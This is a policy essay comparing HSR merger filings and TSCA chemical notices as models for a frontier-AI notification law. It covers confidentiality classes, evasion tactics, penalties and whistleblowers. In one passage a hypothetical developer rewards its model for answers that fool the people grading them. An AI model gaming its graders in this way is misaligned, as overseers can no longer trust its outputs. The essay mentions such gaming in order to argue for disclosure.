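The HSR Act exempts filings from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request government records. It also forbids officials to make the material public, though Congress and its committees may see it, according to the U.S. Code. The Act makes an exception for material relevant to an administrative or court proceeding, so if the FTC sued to stop Calder Foods from buying Northfield Markets, its lawyers could use Calder's board presentation as evidence. The FTC's *Formal Interpretation No. 10* notes that neither the Act nor its rules require officials to warn the company first.

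Officials normally keep even the existence of a filing secret. A lawyer in the FTC's premerger office told an inquirer in 2018 that the staff couldn't say whether anyone had filed. The exception is early termination, which the agencies must announce in the Federal Register. Companies can announce their own deals, and companies listed on a stock exchange often have to.

The best argument for this secrecy is that the people who write Calder's board papers would be less frank if they expected the papers to become public. Companies would also ordinarily hand over much of this material only under legal compulsion, as the Second Circuit noted in *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985). And publishing Calder's pricing plans would give them to every other supermarket, which could weaken the competition that merger review is meant to protect.

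Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check the agencies' work. In 2022 Bloomberg asked for the warning letters that the FTC had sent to companies before they closed their deals. The FTC refused within a week, citing a FOIA exemption for law enforcement records.

Shoppers probably lose little from not seeing a merger filing, since they couldn't do much about Calder's prices even if they read it. But a painter who learns that a hardening agent damages the lungs can wear a respirator or refuse the job. Secrecy about chemicals can therefore harm people even when the regulator has done everything right.

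### How chemical secrecy grew

Under TSCA, a company can ask the EPA to keep parts of its notice from the public by claiming them as confidential business information (CBI). In 2005, GAO reported an EPA estimate that about 95% of premanufacture notices contained at least one such claim.

Companies could claim confidentiality more easily than the EPA could challenge the claim. The agency generally had to treat marked information as confidential unless the company withdrew its claim, another law required disclosure, or the agency's lawyers formally ruled against the claim. Officials challenged about 14 claims a year, mostly those covering health and safety studies of chemicals already in use, and companies withdrew nearly all the challenged claims. Because officials had picked the claims that looked weakest, we can't infer from these withdrawals how many of the rest were unjustified. But a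 1992 EPA study had found extensive problems with inappropriate claims.

In 1994 the EPA proposed that companies justify many confidentiality claims when they made them and that claims lapse unless renewed. Industry strongly opposed the proposal and the EPA never finalized it, according to *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information*. By 2010 companies were claiming confidentiality for the identities of an estimated 16,000 chemicals (EPA's *TSCA Confidential Business Information*).

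When a chemical's identity is secret, the public gets a generic name instead. Marlow Resins' hardening agent might appear as "substituted polyamine," which would fit many chemicals with different hazards. A painter who felt short of breath couldn't use that name to find the right toxicity study, and a researcher who found a study under it wouldn't know which molecule it described.

State officials had the same difficulty, because the EPA generally couldn't share confidential material with them. GAO described a study in which Illinois regulators got access with help from the EPA and the companies. The regulators used the toxicity data to identify substances that emergency planners should know about. They also found companies that had reported information to the EPA but apparently not to the state, even though state rules required it.

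The restrictions also hampered science, because the EPA couldn't give foreign governments confidential data that would have helped them test and improve models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure. GAO found in 2007 that the European Union's chemical law, REACH, placed tighter limits on what companies could keep secret.

Industry representatives told GAO that they wouldn't object to states seeing confidential data under proper safeguards, or to renewing confidentiality claims after five years or more. EPA officials said that states had not pushed very hard for the data. Much of the secrecy seems to have lasted because nobody had to justify it and few people had time to contest it.

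### What Congress changed in 2016

The 2016 amendments rewrote the confidentiality rules, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2613*. A company must certify that it has protected the information, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals couldn't readily discover the information by reverse engineering. For many claims it must also supply supporting facts. Simply asserting that disclosure would cost it money isn't enough, according to EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI*.

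The EPA must review every confidentiality claim for the identity of a chemical that is on sale, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need justification. It selects those others by taking every fourth submission. Claims expire after ten years unless the company shows that it still needs them, but there is no limit on the number of renewals.

Many kinds of information are exempt from all three requirements, including production processes, sales information, customers, exact production volumes, specific uses, and a new chemical's identity before it goes on sale. Marlow can therefore keep its molecule's identity secret during the review without supplying facts to support its confidentiality claim.

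Health and safety studies get much less protection. The EPA may disclose Marlow's toxicity results as soon as it has them, but not details that would reveal how Marlow makes the product or the proportions of a mixture. If the EPA later bans a chemical, the law presumes that confidentiality ends.

Some people can also see information that remains secret from everyone else:

- State, local and tribal governments can obtain it to administer or enforce a law, if they have an agreement with the EPA and can protect it.
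- A doctor or nurse treating an exposed patient can obtain it by explaining the need in writing and signing a confidentiality agreement.
- In an emergency, doctors, poison centers and first responders can get it at once and do the paperwork afterward.
- Congressional committees can obtain it on written request.

So if a painter collapses after spraying Marlow's product, the hospital can learn exactly what the painter inhaled. The EPA must also disclose confidential information when necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

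### Have the repairs worked?

EPA's reviews of confidentiality claims have found many that didn't qualify. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received from June 2016 to April 1, 2025. Of the 10,693 cases in which the agency made a final decision, it approved every claim in 6,483, rejected every claim in 3,042 and approved the rest in part. Companies therefore lost at least part of their claim in 39% of cases. Some may have had a real secret and failed to justify it properly, but either way the old system would have left nearly all of these claims in place.

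The backlog is harder to measure. The EPA lists 17,364 cases as still under review, but its categories add up to 34,871, not the stated total of 25,027. If the total and the other categories are right, only 7,520 cases remain under review. In June 2020, Bergeson & Campbell's *CBI Review Statistics* put the number at 1,994, but the EPA changed its counting method in 2021, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is real.

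A company loses nothing from this delay. The EPA is supposed to decide within 90 days, but if it fails to act, the claim stands by law and the information stays secret.

The same default applies when confidentiality claims expire. The first ten-year claims began to lapse on June 22, 2026. A company must request an extension at least 30 days before its claim expires, and the EPA has to review every request, not just a quarter of them. If the agency doesn't finish in time, or forgets to warn the company, the information stays secret until it does (EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026)). It's too early to tell how much old information will become public.

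The record on health studies is worse. Earthjustice and the Environmental Defense Fund, two groups that campaign for stricter chemical rules, examined 204 new-chemical applications in detail. Earthjustice's *EPA’s Secret Chemical Problem Unveiled* reports that the EPA had withheld or redacted hundreds of health and safety studies, 150 of them in full. The groups were in litigation with the EPA and call the withholding unlawful. The agency conceded in court that some safety data had been redacted from notices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Safety Details Withheld From Public, EPA Concedes* (2020).

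The groups also found that the EPA took an average of 87 days to tell the public about an application. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Conceals Scientific Information on Hundreds of New, Potentially Dangerous Chemicals* argues that this left three days to comment on a 90-day review. In practice, most people would have had longer, because the EPA rarely finishes in 90 days. But in one case out of six, the EPA announced the application after it had already approved the chemical.

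Disputes over confidentiality have continued. In their complaint, *Center for Environ Health v. EPA* (2024), the environmental groups PEER and CEH alleged that the EPA had blacked out test data on PFAS forming in plastic containers because the manufacturer, Inhance, claimed the data were confidential. Inhance's claim may prove partly valid, but the groups had requested the documents more than a year before the complaint.

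The D.C. Circuit has also read the 2016 changes narrowly. According to Midpage's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, the court let the EPA exclude parts of a study report that don't bear on health or environmental effects. It also accepted that a company need not justify an identity claim it already made before a chemical went on sale, unless it makes a new claim afterward.

### Who else may see a filing?

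Merger law restricted disclosure even to other enforcers. In 1984 the attorneys general of Connecticut, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island asked the FTC for confidential access to material on Texaco's $10.1 billion purchase of Getty Oil. States can sue to stop an unlawful merger, and these four promised to protect the information, but the FTC refused by three votes to two.

In *Lieberman*, the Second Circuit found the statute unclear but sided with the FTC, partly because Congress had made an explicit exception for itself and none for the states. The judges also feared delay and doubted that Congress wanted "fifty state attorneys general sitting as oversight committees" over federal merger decisions.

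Agencies and companies have found ways to share filings despite the rule. Merging companies often sign waivers that let federal officials discuss their filings with state or foreign authorities, because inconsistent demands from several regulators would be worse for them than sharing. Under laws that Washington and Colorado passed in 2025, companies that do enough business in either state must also send its attorney general a copy of their federal filing, so the FTC doesn't have to disclose anything. The states must keep the copy confidential, and their laws add no waiting period.

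For AI, the hardest question has been about a foreign government's access to new models. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed the explanation that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported another explanation, "because they're American companies."

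Anthropic then limited the British institute's access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cited Politico. By October 11 the US administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

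The security argument has some force, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software shows whoever holds it how to break into American hospitals and banks. A short head start for the people fixing those flaws could help. But British hospitals have the same flaws, and the British institute may notice a danger that US testers miss. It can't do that before release if its turn comes too late.

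A notice law could settle this in advance by letting developers give named foreign testers the same filing and model access from the first day, with a delay only if US officials identify a particular flaw that needs fixing first. Otherwise, access depends on a private White House request, which can change within three weeks, as this one did. Officials could also share their own findings if the law allowed it, but copying the HSR Act's secrecy rule would probably prevent that unless the developer signed a waiver.

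### Sorting an AI notice into four classes

In a chemical notice, the public most needs the toxicity results, and the trade secret is the formula. An AI notice is harder to divide into public and confidential parts, because the evidence that a model is dangerous may also help people misuse it. For example, a transcript in which Tarn 4 explains how to make a pathogen more contagious would be useful to reviewers, but also to anybody trying to make one.

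The law could sort the contents of the notice into four classes:

| Contents | Class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name, general type of model, filing date, stage of review | Public | Outsiders can follow the review without learning how to copy the model |
| Test scores, outline of safeguards, serious failures the developer has fixed, conditions of release | Public after release | Users need them, and rivals can test the model for themselves by then |
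| Dangerous transcripts, unfixed software flaws, ways around safeguards | Regulator only | Attackers could use them |
| Training methods, executives' safety memos | Regulator only | Rivals could copy the methods; publicity would make the memos less frank |
| Weights, full training data | Never leaves the developer | Reviewers can test the model without a copy, and nobody can undo a theft |

Test scores should be public even when they are embarrassing. Tarn would have to publish that its model completed 12 of 40 steps in a biological test, but not which steps or how it completed them. Publishing the scores before release would reveal to rivals what Tarn was about to sell. Publishing them at release mostly avoids this problem.

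Some models never reach the public, though. If Tarn withdraws Tarn 4 or uses it only inside the company, a rule requiring publication "after release" might never take effect. The law could require publication at release or six months after the review ends, whichever comes first. A withdrawn model might need only a short entry giving the type of danger officials found.

The public needs to know what each safeguard is for and how often it failed in tests, but not the exact wording that defeats a filter. Reviewers who find a flaw in another company's software should tell that company at once, and publish the flaw after the company has had time to fix it.

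**Training methods** are probably the easiest item to overclaim as confidential. A new method may be worth billions of dollars, and reviewers usually need only enough detail to understand what could have gone wrong. But a developer shouldn't be able to hide a safety problem by calling it a training method. If Tarn rewarded its model for answers that fooled the people grading them, the public summary should disclose the resulting risk, even if it leaves out the details of the method.

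Some tests are harder to arrange when the weights stay with the developer. Officials may not want Tarn to see classified questions about nuclear weapons, and Tarn doesn't want officials to take its model. They could run those tests on an isolated machine at Tarn's site, with officials controlling the questions and logs and Tarn controlling the storage. This would cost more than ordinary remote access, so it makes sense only for the most sensitive tests. Sedge Labs will publish its weights, but until then it has the same reason to keep them in-house.

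The treatment of undecided confidentiality claims should depend on the harm a mistake would cause. If the Frontier Review Office hasn't ruled on a commercial claim by the release date, the information should become public, which would give developers a reason to make few claims and justify them well. If the claim is that publication would help attackers, the information should stay confidential until the office rules, because officials could still publish it later but couldn't retract a weapon recipe once it was out. With 40 notices a year, the office could review every claim instead of a quarter of them.

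Ten years is also too long for most commercial secrets in a field where Tarn releases a model every 16 days. One or two years would be enough for many of them. The office could review the dangerous material at the same intervals and publish whatever had become harmless.

### Theft, leaks and insider trading

An office that held filings from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for foreign spies, because one break-in could give them what would otherwise take several. Government systems aren't always equipped to protect confidential filings. EPA's *Reviewing New Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* warns companies not to email confidential information to the agency, because its email system isn't secure enough.

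The most reliable protection is not to collect what reviewers don't need, which is why the fourth class matters. For the third class, the office could start with the precautions GAO described for federal agencies receiving confidential chemical data. Those agencies briefed staff on security, kept the material off systems open to the internet, and locked it away when nobody was using it. An AI office would also need to log every time somebody opened a file and delete dangerous transcripts once it no longer needed them.

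Under TSCA, an official or contractor who knowingly and willfully leaks protected information can go to prison for up to a year. An AI law could adopt the same penalty, but it should explicitly protect reviewers who take concerns to Congress or an inspector general. The EPA scientists who complained that managers had removed hazard findings could hardly have explained their complaints without discussing confidential chemicals.

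Secret filings also give the people who see them a chance to profit. Someone who knows about a merger in advance can buy the target's shares, which usually jump when the deal is announced. News of a powerful model could likewise move the shares of its developer, of chip makers, or of software companies whose products it might replace. Insider trading law already applies to federal employees, but it's easier to prevent such trades than to prove them afterward. Reviewers and contractors should be barred from owning shares in the affected companies and from betting on prediction markets, some of which take bets on when new models will appear.

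Publishing the fact of filing on the first day would also help, since nobody can profit from knowing what is already public. Developers would lose some of the surprise of a release, but chemical companies already accept a similar loss when the EPA announces their notices under generic names.

### California's black bars

California's SB 53 lets the developer decide what to keep confidential. A company may redact its published safety framework and transparency reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the nature of what it removed and keep the unredacted text for five years, according to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*.

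No official has to approve a redaction first, so the system looks much like TSCA before 2016. The duty to describe each redaction improves on that, and the five-year rule would let an investigator later compare the redacted and unredacted versions. But confidentiality claims don't expire, and the state doesn't routinely check a sample of them.

Suppose Tarn says in its report that it removed part of its biological risk assessment "for public safety." A reader can't tell whether the missing passage is a laboratory procedure, which nobody should publish, or a score showing that Tarn 4 failed the test. Under the four-class scheme, Tarn would have to publish the score, and officials would already have read the procedure.

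The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to let government check what companies say about their risks. Officials can't do this for redacted passages they haven't seen. Illinois may do somewhat better from 2028 because its outside auditors will be able to read the unredacted documents. California could get much of the same benefit without an audit by asking developers for the full text of one in four redacted reports, the share of submissions that the EPA already reviews.

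## How do filers avoid or game notification?

Companies have four main ways around a notification rule. They can keep a deal or product below the filing threshold, describe it as something the rule doesn't cover, go ahead before the waiting period ends, or file a misleading notice that leaves out damaging information. The last two are illegal, but staying below a threshold usually isn't. Many companies stay below it without trying, so deliberate avoidance is hard to measure.

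### What happened when the merger threshold rose

An amendment that took effect in 2001 raised the minimum deal size for an HSR filing from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used the change as a natural experiment, comparing deals from 1994 to 2011 that it exempted with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, the paper compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to remove a competitor, with all other mergers.

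Notifications fell by 70%, and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Same-industry mergers then rose sharply compared with other mergers among the exempt deals, but not among larger deals. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) estimates the rise at 324 mergers a year. The companies sold in such deals had average revenue of about $15.4 million, so the extra mergers affected roughly $50 billion of output over ten years. The estimates barely changed when Wollmann excluded software companies or deals above $150 million.

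This comparison comes closer to showing whether review deters harmful mergers, because competitors started attempting deals they had apparently avoided until they no longer had to report them. The drop in chemical notices after 2016 couldn't show whether review deters harmful products.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but objects that nobody had shown these mergers did any harm. The study's industry codes are much broader than real markets, so two companies can share a code without competing. In 52 of 80 price-fixing indictments from 1970 to 1980, the industry was at least 100 times as large as the market the cartel affected.

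Wollmann's later research on dialysis clinics answers much of this objection for one industry. Patients need treatment several times a week and choose a clinic nearby, so a market may contain only two clinics. Each is worth $3 million to $5 million. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of them in deals that companies had to report. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that the FTC made companies sell clinics in nearly 90% of the reported cases that would have left a highly concentrated market, but almost never in comparable unreported cases.

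Unreported purchases that sharply reduced local competition harmed patients. Survival rates fell by two percentage points from 86%, and hospitalization rates rose by four points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. He leaves out the companies' own costs, but these would have been far smaller than the benefits. Even if buyer and seller had each spent $21,600 on a form for each of the roughly 2,000 unreported clinics, the total would have been about $86 million.

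Companies that don't have to file can also avoid attention by saying little in public. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* covers more than 123,000 deals and finds that the companies never published a price in about 60% of them. After 2001, deals without a published price grew by nearly 50% relative to the rest. Law firms often warn clients that an announcement can alert officials to a merger they might otherwise miss.

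Other researchers have mostly found similar evidence. *Stealth mergers and investment outcomes* reports that both buyers in below-threshold mergers and their competitors earned unusually high stock returns. Competitors normally lose when a merger creates a more efficient company, so their gains suggest that investors expected higher prices. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* also links the 2001 change to more same-industry deals, but it finds a shift toward larger deals, which would be surprising if companies were mainly keeping deals below the threshold to avoid notification.

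### Drug deals just below the line

More mergers below a threshold don't prove that anyone adjusted a price to stay below it. Wollmann couldn't test well for such adjustments because companies often choose round prices. He counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million and no more than ten in each of the narrow price bands around it.

The drug industry provides better evidence. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. A killer acquisition is one in which a company buys a possible competitor to shut down its product. The paper counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease by the same mechanism.

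Development was 23.4% less likely to continue after an overlapping purchase than after other purchases. The researchers estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They found little support for the innocent explanations they tested, such as buyers keeping only the best projects or moving the scientists to better ones.

They then looked at deals within 5% of the HSR threshold. A small drug developer has few sales or assets, so the higher threshold usually applies, which started at $200 million and is now $535.5 million. Only overlapping deals clustered just below it.

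| Outcome for the purchased drug | Just below the threshold | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the market | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Discontinued | 94.6% | 83.3% |

The groups may be small, since one launch among 56 drugs would also give 1.8%. But there was no significant difference around a made-up threshold based on $150 million, which makes it less likely that cheaper drugs were simply worse. I find the clustering most persuasive, because it is hard to see why only buyers with a competing drug would keep agreeing on prices just under the filing threshold.

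### Are chemical exemptions a way out?

Exemption applications' share of the new-chemical submissions companies send the EPA rose from 48% in fiscal 2017 to 56% in fiscal 2024, according to EPA figures. Over that period, full notices fell by 57% and exemption applications by 42%, so some companies may be choosing a small exempt product to avoid a long wait.

Most of this still looks like companies using the exemption as intended. The EPA reviews each application, and sometimes approves it only if the company accepts extra limits on processing, use or disposal. A low-volume exemption also covers only the company that applied for it. If Marlow Resins cut its planned output to 10,000 kilograms to qualify, fewer painters would breathe its hardening agent, which is partly why the exemption exists.

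If Marlow promised 10,000 kilograms and made 50,000, that would be evasion. Officials could look for signs of this by using the drug researchers' method to check whether planned volumes cluster just under the limit, then inspecting production records at the companies in that cluster.

### When is an old practice new?

A company can also argue that the rule doesn't describe its activities. Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, has treated plastic containers with fluorine since 1983 to stop their contents from leaking. It treats about 200 million containers a year, according to PEER's *Judge rejects enviro push for EPA ban on some forever chemicals production*. The process also creates PFAS, which can get into the contents.

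In July 2020 the EPA issued a significant new use rule for a group of PFAS. Companies already making or using them could have asked the agency to leave their use out of the rule. Inhance, a fluorination company, hadn't asked, and the EPA's list of industries that the rule might affect didn't include fluorination. In March 2022 the EPA told Inhance it was violating the rule. The company filed notices that December but insisted it didn't have to. A year later, the EPA issued two orders covering nine PFAS, which Inhance said would bankrupt it.

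The Fifth Circuit vacated the orders in March 2024 in *Inhance Technologies, L.L.C. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. The EPA had argued that a use is "new" if the agency didn't previously know about it. Judge Cory Wilson (2024) held that a 40-year-old process isn't new in any ordinary sense. He reasoned that TSCA requires notice before production starts and has a separate procedure, under section 6, for chemicals already in use. That procedure requires the EPA to weigh the costs of a restriction. Wilson also thought it unfair to penalize a company for missing a deadline that it had no reason to think applied to it.

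Inhance may not have been trying to avoid notification. Wilson wrote that neither the company nor the EPA knew about the PFAS until 2022, although PEER says it and another group had traced contamination to the process in 2020. But the ruling could help companies that do want to avoid notification, because a company with an obscure process now has less reason to come forward. *What's New?*, by Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that represented Inhance, explains that industry used to bear much of the burden of telling the EPA about existing uses, and that the decision shifts this burden in at least some cases.

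The EPA can still act under section 6, but environmental groups have struggled to make it move faster. On May 1, 2026, the D.C. Circuit dismissed two groups' suit over PFAS from fluorinated containers (Borst, 2026, *DC Circuit dismisses case for fast-tracked PFAS review*).

An AI developer that had used a model internally for a year before a notice law took effect could argue, as Inhance did, that its use was not new. Congress could prevent this by giving developers 90 days to list their existing models and uses, and defining anything not on the list as new. The first TSCA Inventory worked much like this for chemicals.

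### Hiring the team and licensing the model

AI companies have gotten most of what a merger offers without buying a company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and took a non-exclusive license to its models, reportedly for about $650 million in total. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI later that year.

According to The Global Legal Post, the HSR Act covers purchases of shares and assets, including "certain exclusive licenses." Hiring a start-up's staff isn't buying an asset, and neither, generally, is taking a license that leaves the start-up free to license its models to others. Avoiding review may not be the only motive for these deals, since they are also quick and the buyer doesn't take on the start-up's debts and lawsuits.

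The FTC reportedly opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft had structured its deal with Inflection to avoid review. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology together amounted to a merger, which gave it the power to review the deal. It then cleared the deal. US officials may widen the HSR Act's reach when they rewrite the filing rules, but no new rule would take effect before 2027.

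Some exemptions depend on the filer's intent, which makes them easy to stretch. Ryan Cohen, the chief executive of GameStop, bought Wells Fargo shares without filing. The government alleged that the exemption for investment-only stakes didn't cover the purchase, because he meant to influence the bank's decisions. Cohen agreed to pay $985,320, according to FTC and Department of Justice records.

### Taking control before the wait ends

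Merging companies "jump the gun" if they start acting as one company during the waiting period. In January 2025 the FTC accused three oil companies of doing this. Verdun had agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. According to the complaint, EP let Verdun and XCL, a company under the same management, take over important parts of its daily operations before the deal closed.

The three agreed to pay $5.6 million, then a record for gun jumping, and a court entered the judgment in February 2026. The penalty was 0.4% of the deal's value. A buyer that expected to profit from early control might accept a penalty of that size.

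### A chart revised "for HSR purposes"

The largest case about misleading filings is the Justice Department's January 2025 suit against KKR, a private equity firm, over at least 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. According to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026), the department alleged that KKR altered documents in eight deals, left out required documents in ten, and didn't file at all in two, with some deals counted more than once.

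The Department of Justice's complaint (2025) alleges that a KKR partner told a subordinate to "revise" a chart "for HSR purposes," and that the subordinate then deleted material on "Competitive Behavior" from a presentation about the deal. The department also alleges that such changes hid plans for a "roll up" in at least two deals, which means buying many small companies in one industry until the buyer has market power (Nixon Peabody's *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations* (2026)).

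If the allegations are true, the edits defeated the purpose of 4(c) documents, which are useful only if officials see what the executives saw.

KKR called the errors "immaterial" and the possible penalties of more than $650 million "draconian," according to Law360's *United States Of America v. KKR & Co. Inc. et al*. On August 26, 2026, the Justice Department announced that KKR had agreed to pay $250 million, more than 20 times any earlier HSR penalty. White & Case's *HSR compliance* (2026) compares this with a recent $12 million settlement with Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech. KKR still disputes the government's account of its conduct, according to MLex's *KKR to pay record $250M fine to US DOJ* (2026).

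In early September the agreement was still awaiting public comment and a judge's approval. *KKR Agreed a Record $250 Million Civil Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) reports that KKR expects outside law firms to reimburse it for the penalty. Reimbursement would make the penalty deter KKR less, but it would give law firms a strong reason to check their clients' filings.

Besides the civil settlement, KKR faced a criminal investigation into whether somebody had withheld deal information on purpose, Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Won Access to KKR’s Emails With Lawyers in Probe of PE Deals* (2026) reported in April. The European Union's antitrust enforcer has also alleged that KKR may have given it misleading information about the purchase of NetCo, according to Law360's *EU Says PE Firm KKR May Have Misled Merger Review*.

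### The same tactics with AI models

A frontier AI law would face versions of all these tactics. The table pairs each with a rule that would make it harder.

| Tactic | Precedent | What a developer might do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay under the threshold | Deals just below the HSR line | Split training or upgrades into small steps | Add the steps together |
| | | Distill a small model from a large one | Test distilled models for dangerous abilities |
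| Redefine the act | Inhance; license-and-hire deals | Call a new model an update, or launch it abroad first | Judge the release by its substance; cover the first release anywhere |
| Act before clearance | XCL, Verdun and EP | Run a "preview" with a million users | Limit a preview's size and length |
| File a misleading notice | KKR | Edit the safety memo before filing it | Certification, document checks, whistleblower protection |

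Filers can avoid notification by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose a law requires a new notice when an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by at least five points. A developer could release ten updates that add three points each, taking the model from 20% to 50% without filing. If the law measured the change from the last version that officials reviewed, the second update would need a notice. The HSR Act similarly counts all the shares a buyer will own after a purchase, including those bought earlier, so buying in small lots doesn't avoid a filing.

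The same principle applies to training compute. Three training stages of 4 × 10^25 operations are each below a threshold of 10^26, but together they exceed it. California already adds later fine-tuning to the total.

**Distillation** is harder to cover. Tarn 4 Mini was trained with only 2 × 10^25 operations, but it learned from a flagship model trained with 15 times as many. The law could add the flagship's computing to the small model's total, but that would also catch many harmless small models. It would be better to require developers to test distilled models and file only for those that exceed the capability threshold.

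**A developer could delay notification by running a long preview.** If Tarn gives its flagship to 500 companies with 2,000 employees each, a million people can use the model before its official release. The law could treat a preview as a release once it passes, say, 10,000 users or 60 days.

**Launching abroad.** Merger law exempts many purchases of foreign companies and assets, which makes sense when their effect on American customers is small. But an American can download weights from a foreign website in minutes, or use a hosted model through a foreign server. Developers that do business in the United States should therefore have to notify before a model's first release anywhere. Regulators would still have little power over a developer with no American staff, customers or assets.

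### Rules for tactics nobody has thought of

Developers will find tactics that aren't on any list, so the law also needs a general anti-avoidance rule. Under the FTC's rule for mergers, officials disregard any device that companies use for the purpose of avoiding a filing, and apply the HSR Act to the substance of the deal. The overlapping drug deals clustered below the threshold despite this rule, probably because purpose is hard to prove when a buyer can claim that the price simply matched the company's value.

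An AI law could avoid the problem by basing the filing requirement on what a release does, regardless of why the developer structured it that way. This would leave honest developers less certain about when to file. If the Frontier Review Office had to reply within a few days, they could ask it in advance, as Marlow can ask the EPA whether its chemical is new.

Officials also need the power to call in a release that no filing rule covers. They could then order the developer to submit a notice and, if the model runs on the developer's servers, to stop adding users during the review. US antitrust agencies can already challenge mergers of any size. In 2021 the European Commission tried to extend its reach by encouraging national authorities to refer mergers that fell below national filing thresholds. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024, in a case about Illumina's purchase of Grail, that the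 Commission couldn't accept referrals of mergers that those authorities had no power to review themselves. Congress should therefore explicitly include a call-in power in the law. The power could expire six months after each release, so that small developers don't face the possibility of review indefinitely.

Calling in a model after its weights are public would achieve much less, so the filing rule has to be broad enough to cover open-weight models before release.

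### Penalties a large developer would notice

Breaking the HSR Act's filing or waiting rules can cost a company up to $53,088 a day, or $19.4 million a year. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and an HSR penalty at the full daily rate would exceed that on the 19th day. Tarn, with annual revenue of $2 billion, brings in $1 million in less than five hours.

Suppose Tarn's new flagship would raise its revenue by 10%, or about $548,000 a day. Releasing it 30 days early would bring in $16.4 million before costs, while the maximum HSR penalty for those 30 days would be $1.6 million, leaving Tarn with $14.8 million. The same penalty would hurt Sedge Labs much more, because the daily maximum of $53,088 is almost half of its average daily revenue but only 1% of Tarn's.

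A penalty of 0.1% of annual revenue per day would treat Tarn and Sedge more equally. Thirty days of penalties would cost Tarn $60 million and Sedge $1.2 million, or 3% of annual revenue for each. If officials caught only one early release in three, Tarn's expected penalty would be $20 million, still more than it stood to gain. The law would also need a minimum penalty, since a start-up with rich investors may have almost no revenue.

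Honest mistakes deserve gentler treatment, or companies will hide them. The antitrust agencies generally don't seek a penalty the first time a company inadvertently fails to file, if the company promptly corrects and explains the mistake. They received 31 of these late filings in fiscal 2025 and brought three penalty cases.

### Who would know?

Antitrust officials find unreported mergers by reading the news and listening to competitors, customers and suppliers. An AI office could find many unreported releases the same way. But outsiders can't tell if somebody deleted a paragraph from a safety memo before filing it, so officials would depend on people inside the company to tell them.

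California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the edited memo would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and an outside contractor might have even less protection. A federal notice law could cover everyone who works on a model or its filing, including contractors and outside testers, and let them take confidential documents directly to the review office.

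The regulator could also pay whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, someone whose report led the regulator to collect $250 million would receive $25 million to $75 million. Large rewards attract weak claims too, so an office with 30 reviewers would need separate staff to sort them.

The office could do some checking without an informant. It could require developers to keep the original of every document they file, and ask for the originals and edit histories behind one notice in ten. With 40 notices a year, the office would make four checks, few enough to do thoroughly, and no employee could be sure that an edited memo would go undetected.

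## How do the 2026 proposals for frontier models compare with the two precedents?

None of the four most detailed proposals of 2026 would create a full notification regime like the HSR Act's, which has both a waiting period and a power to go to court. OpenAI's proposal would make developers submit their most capable models for testing before release, but officials couldn't stop a release whatever the results. The proposals from Anthropic, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation each offer some way to stop a dangerous model, but they wouldn't make developers wait for officials before releasing a model.

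### OpenAI: testing without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it properly. Once CAISI had enough staff, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It would test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

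The law would set a deadline for the evaluation, though OpenAI doesn't propose how long CAISI should have. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computing power, the developer could release the model "without penalty."

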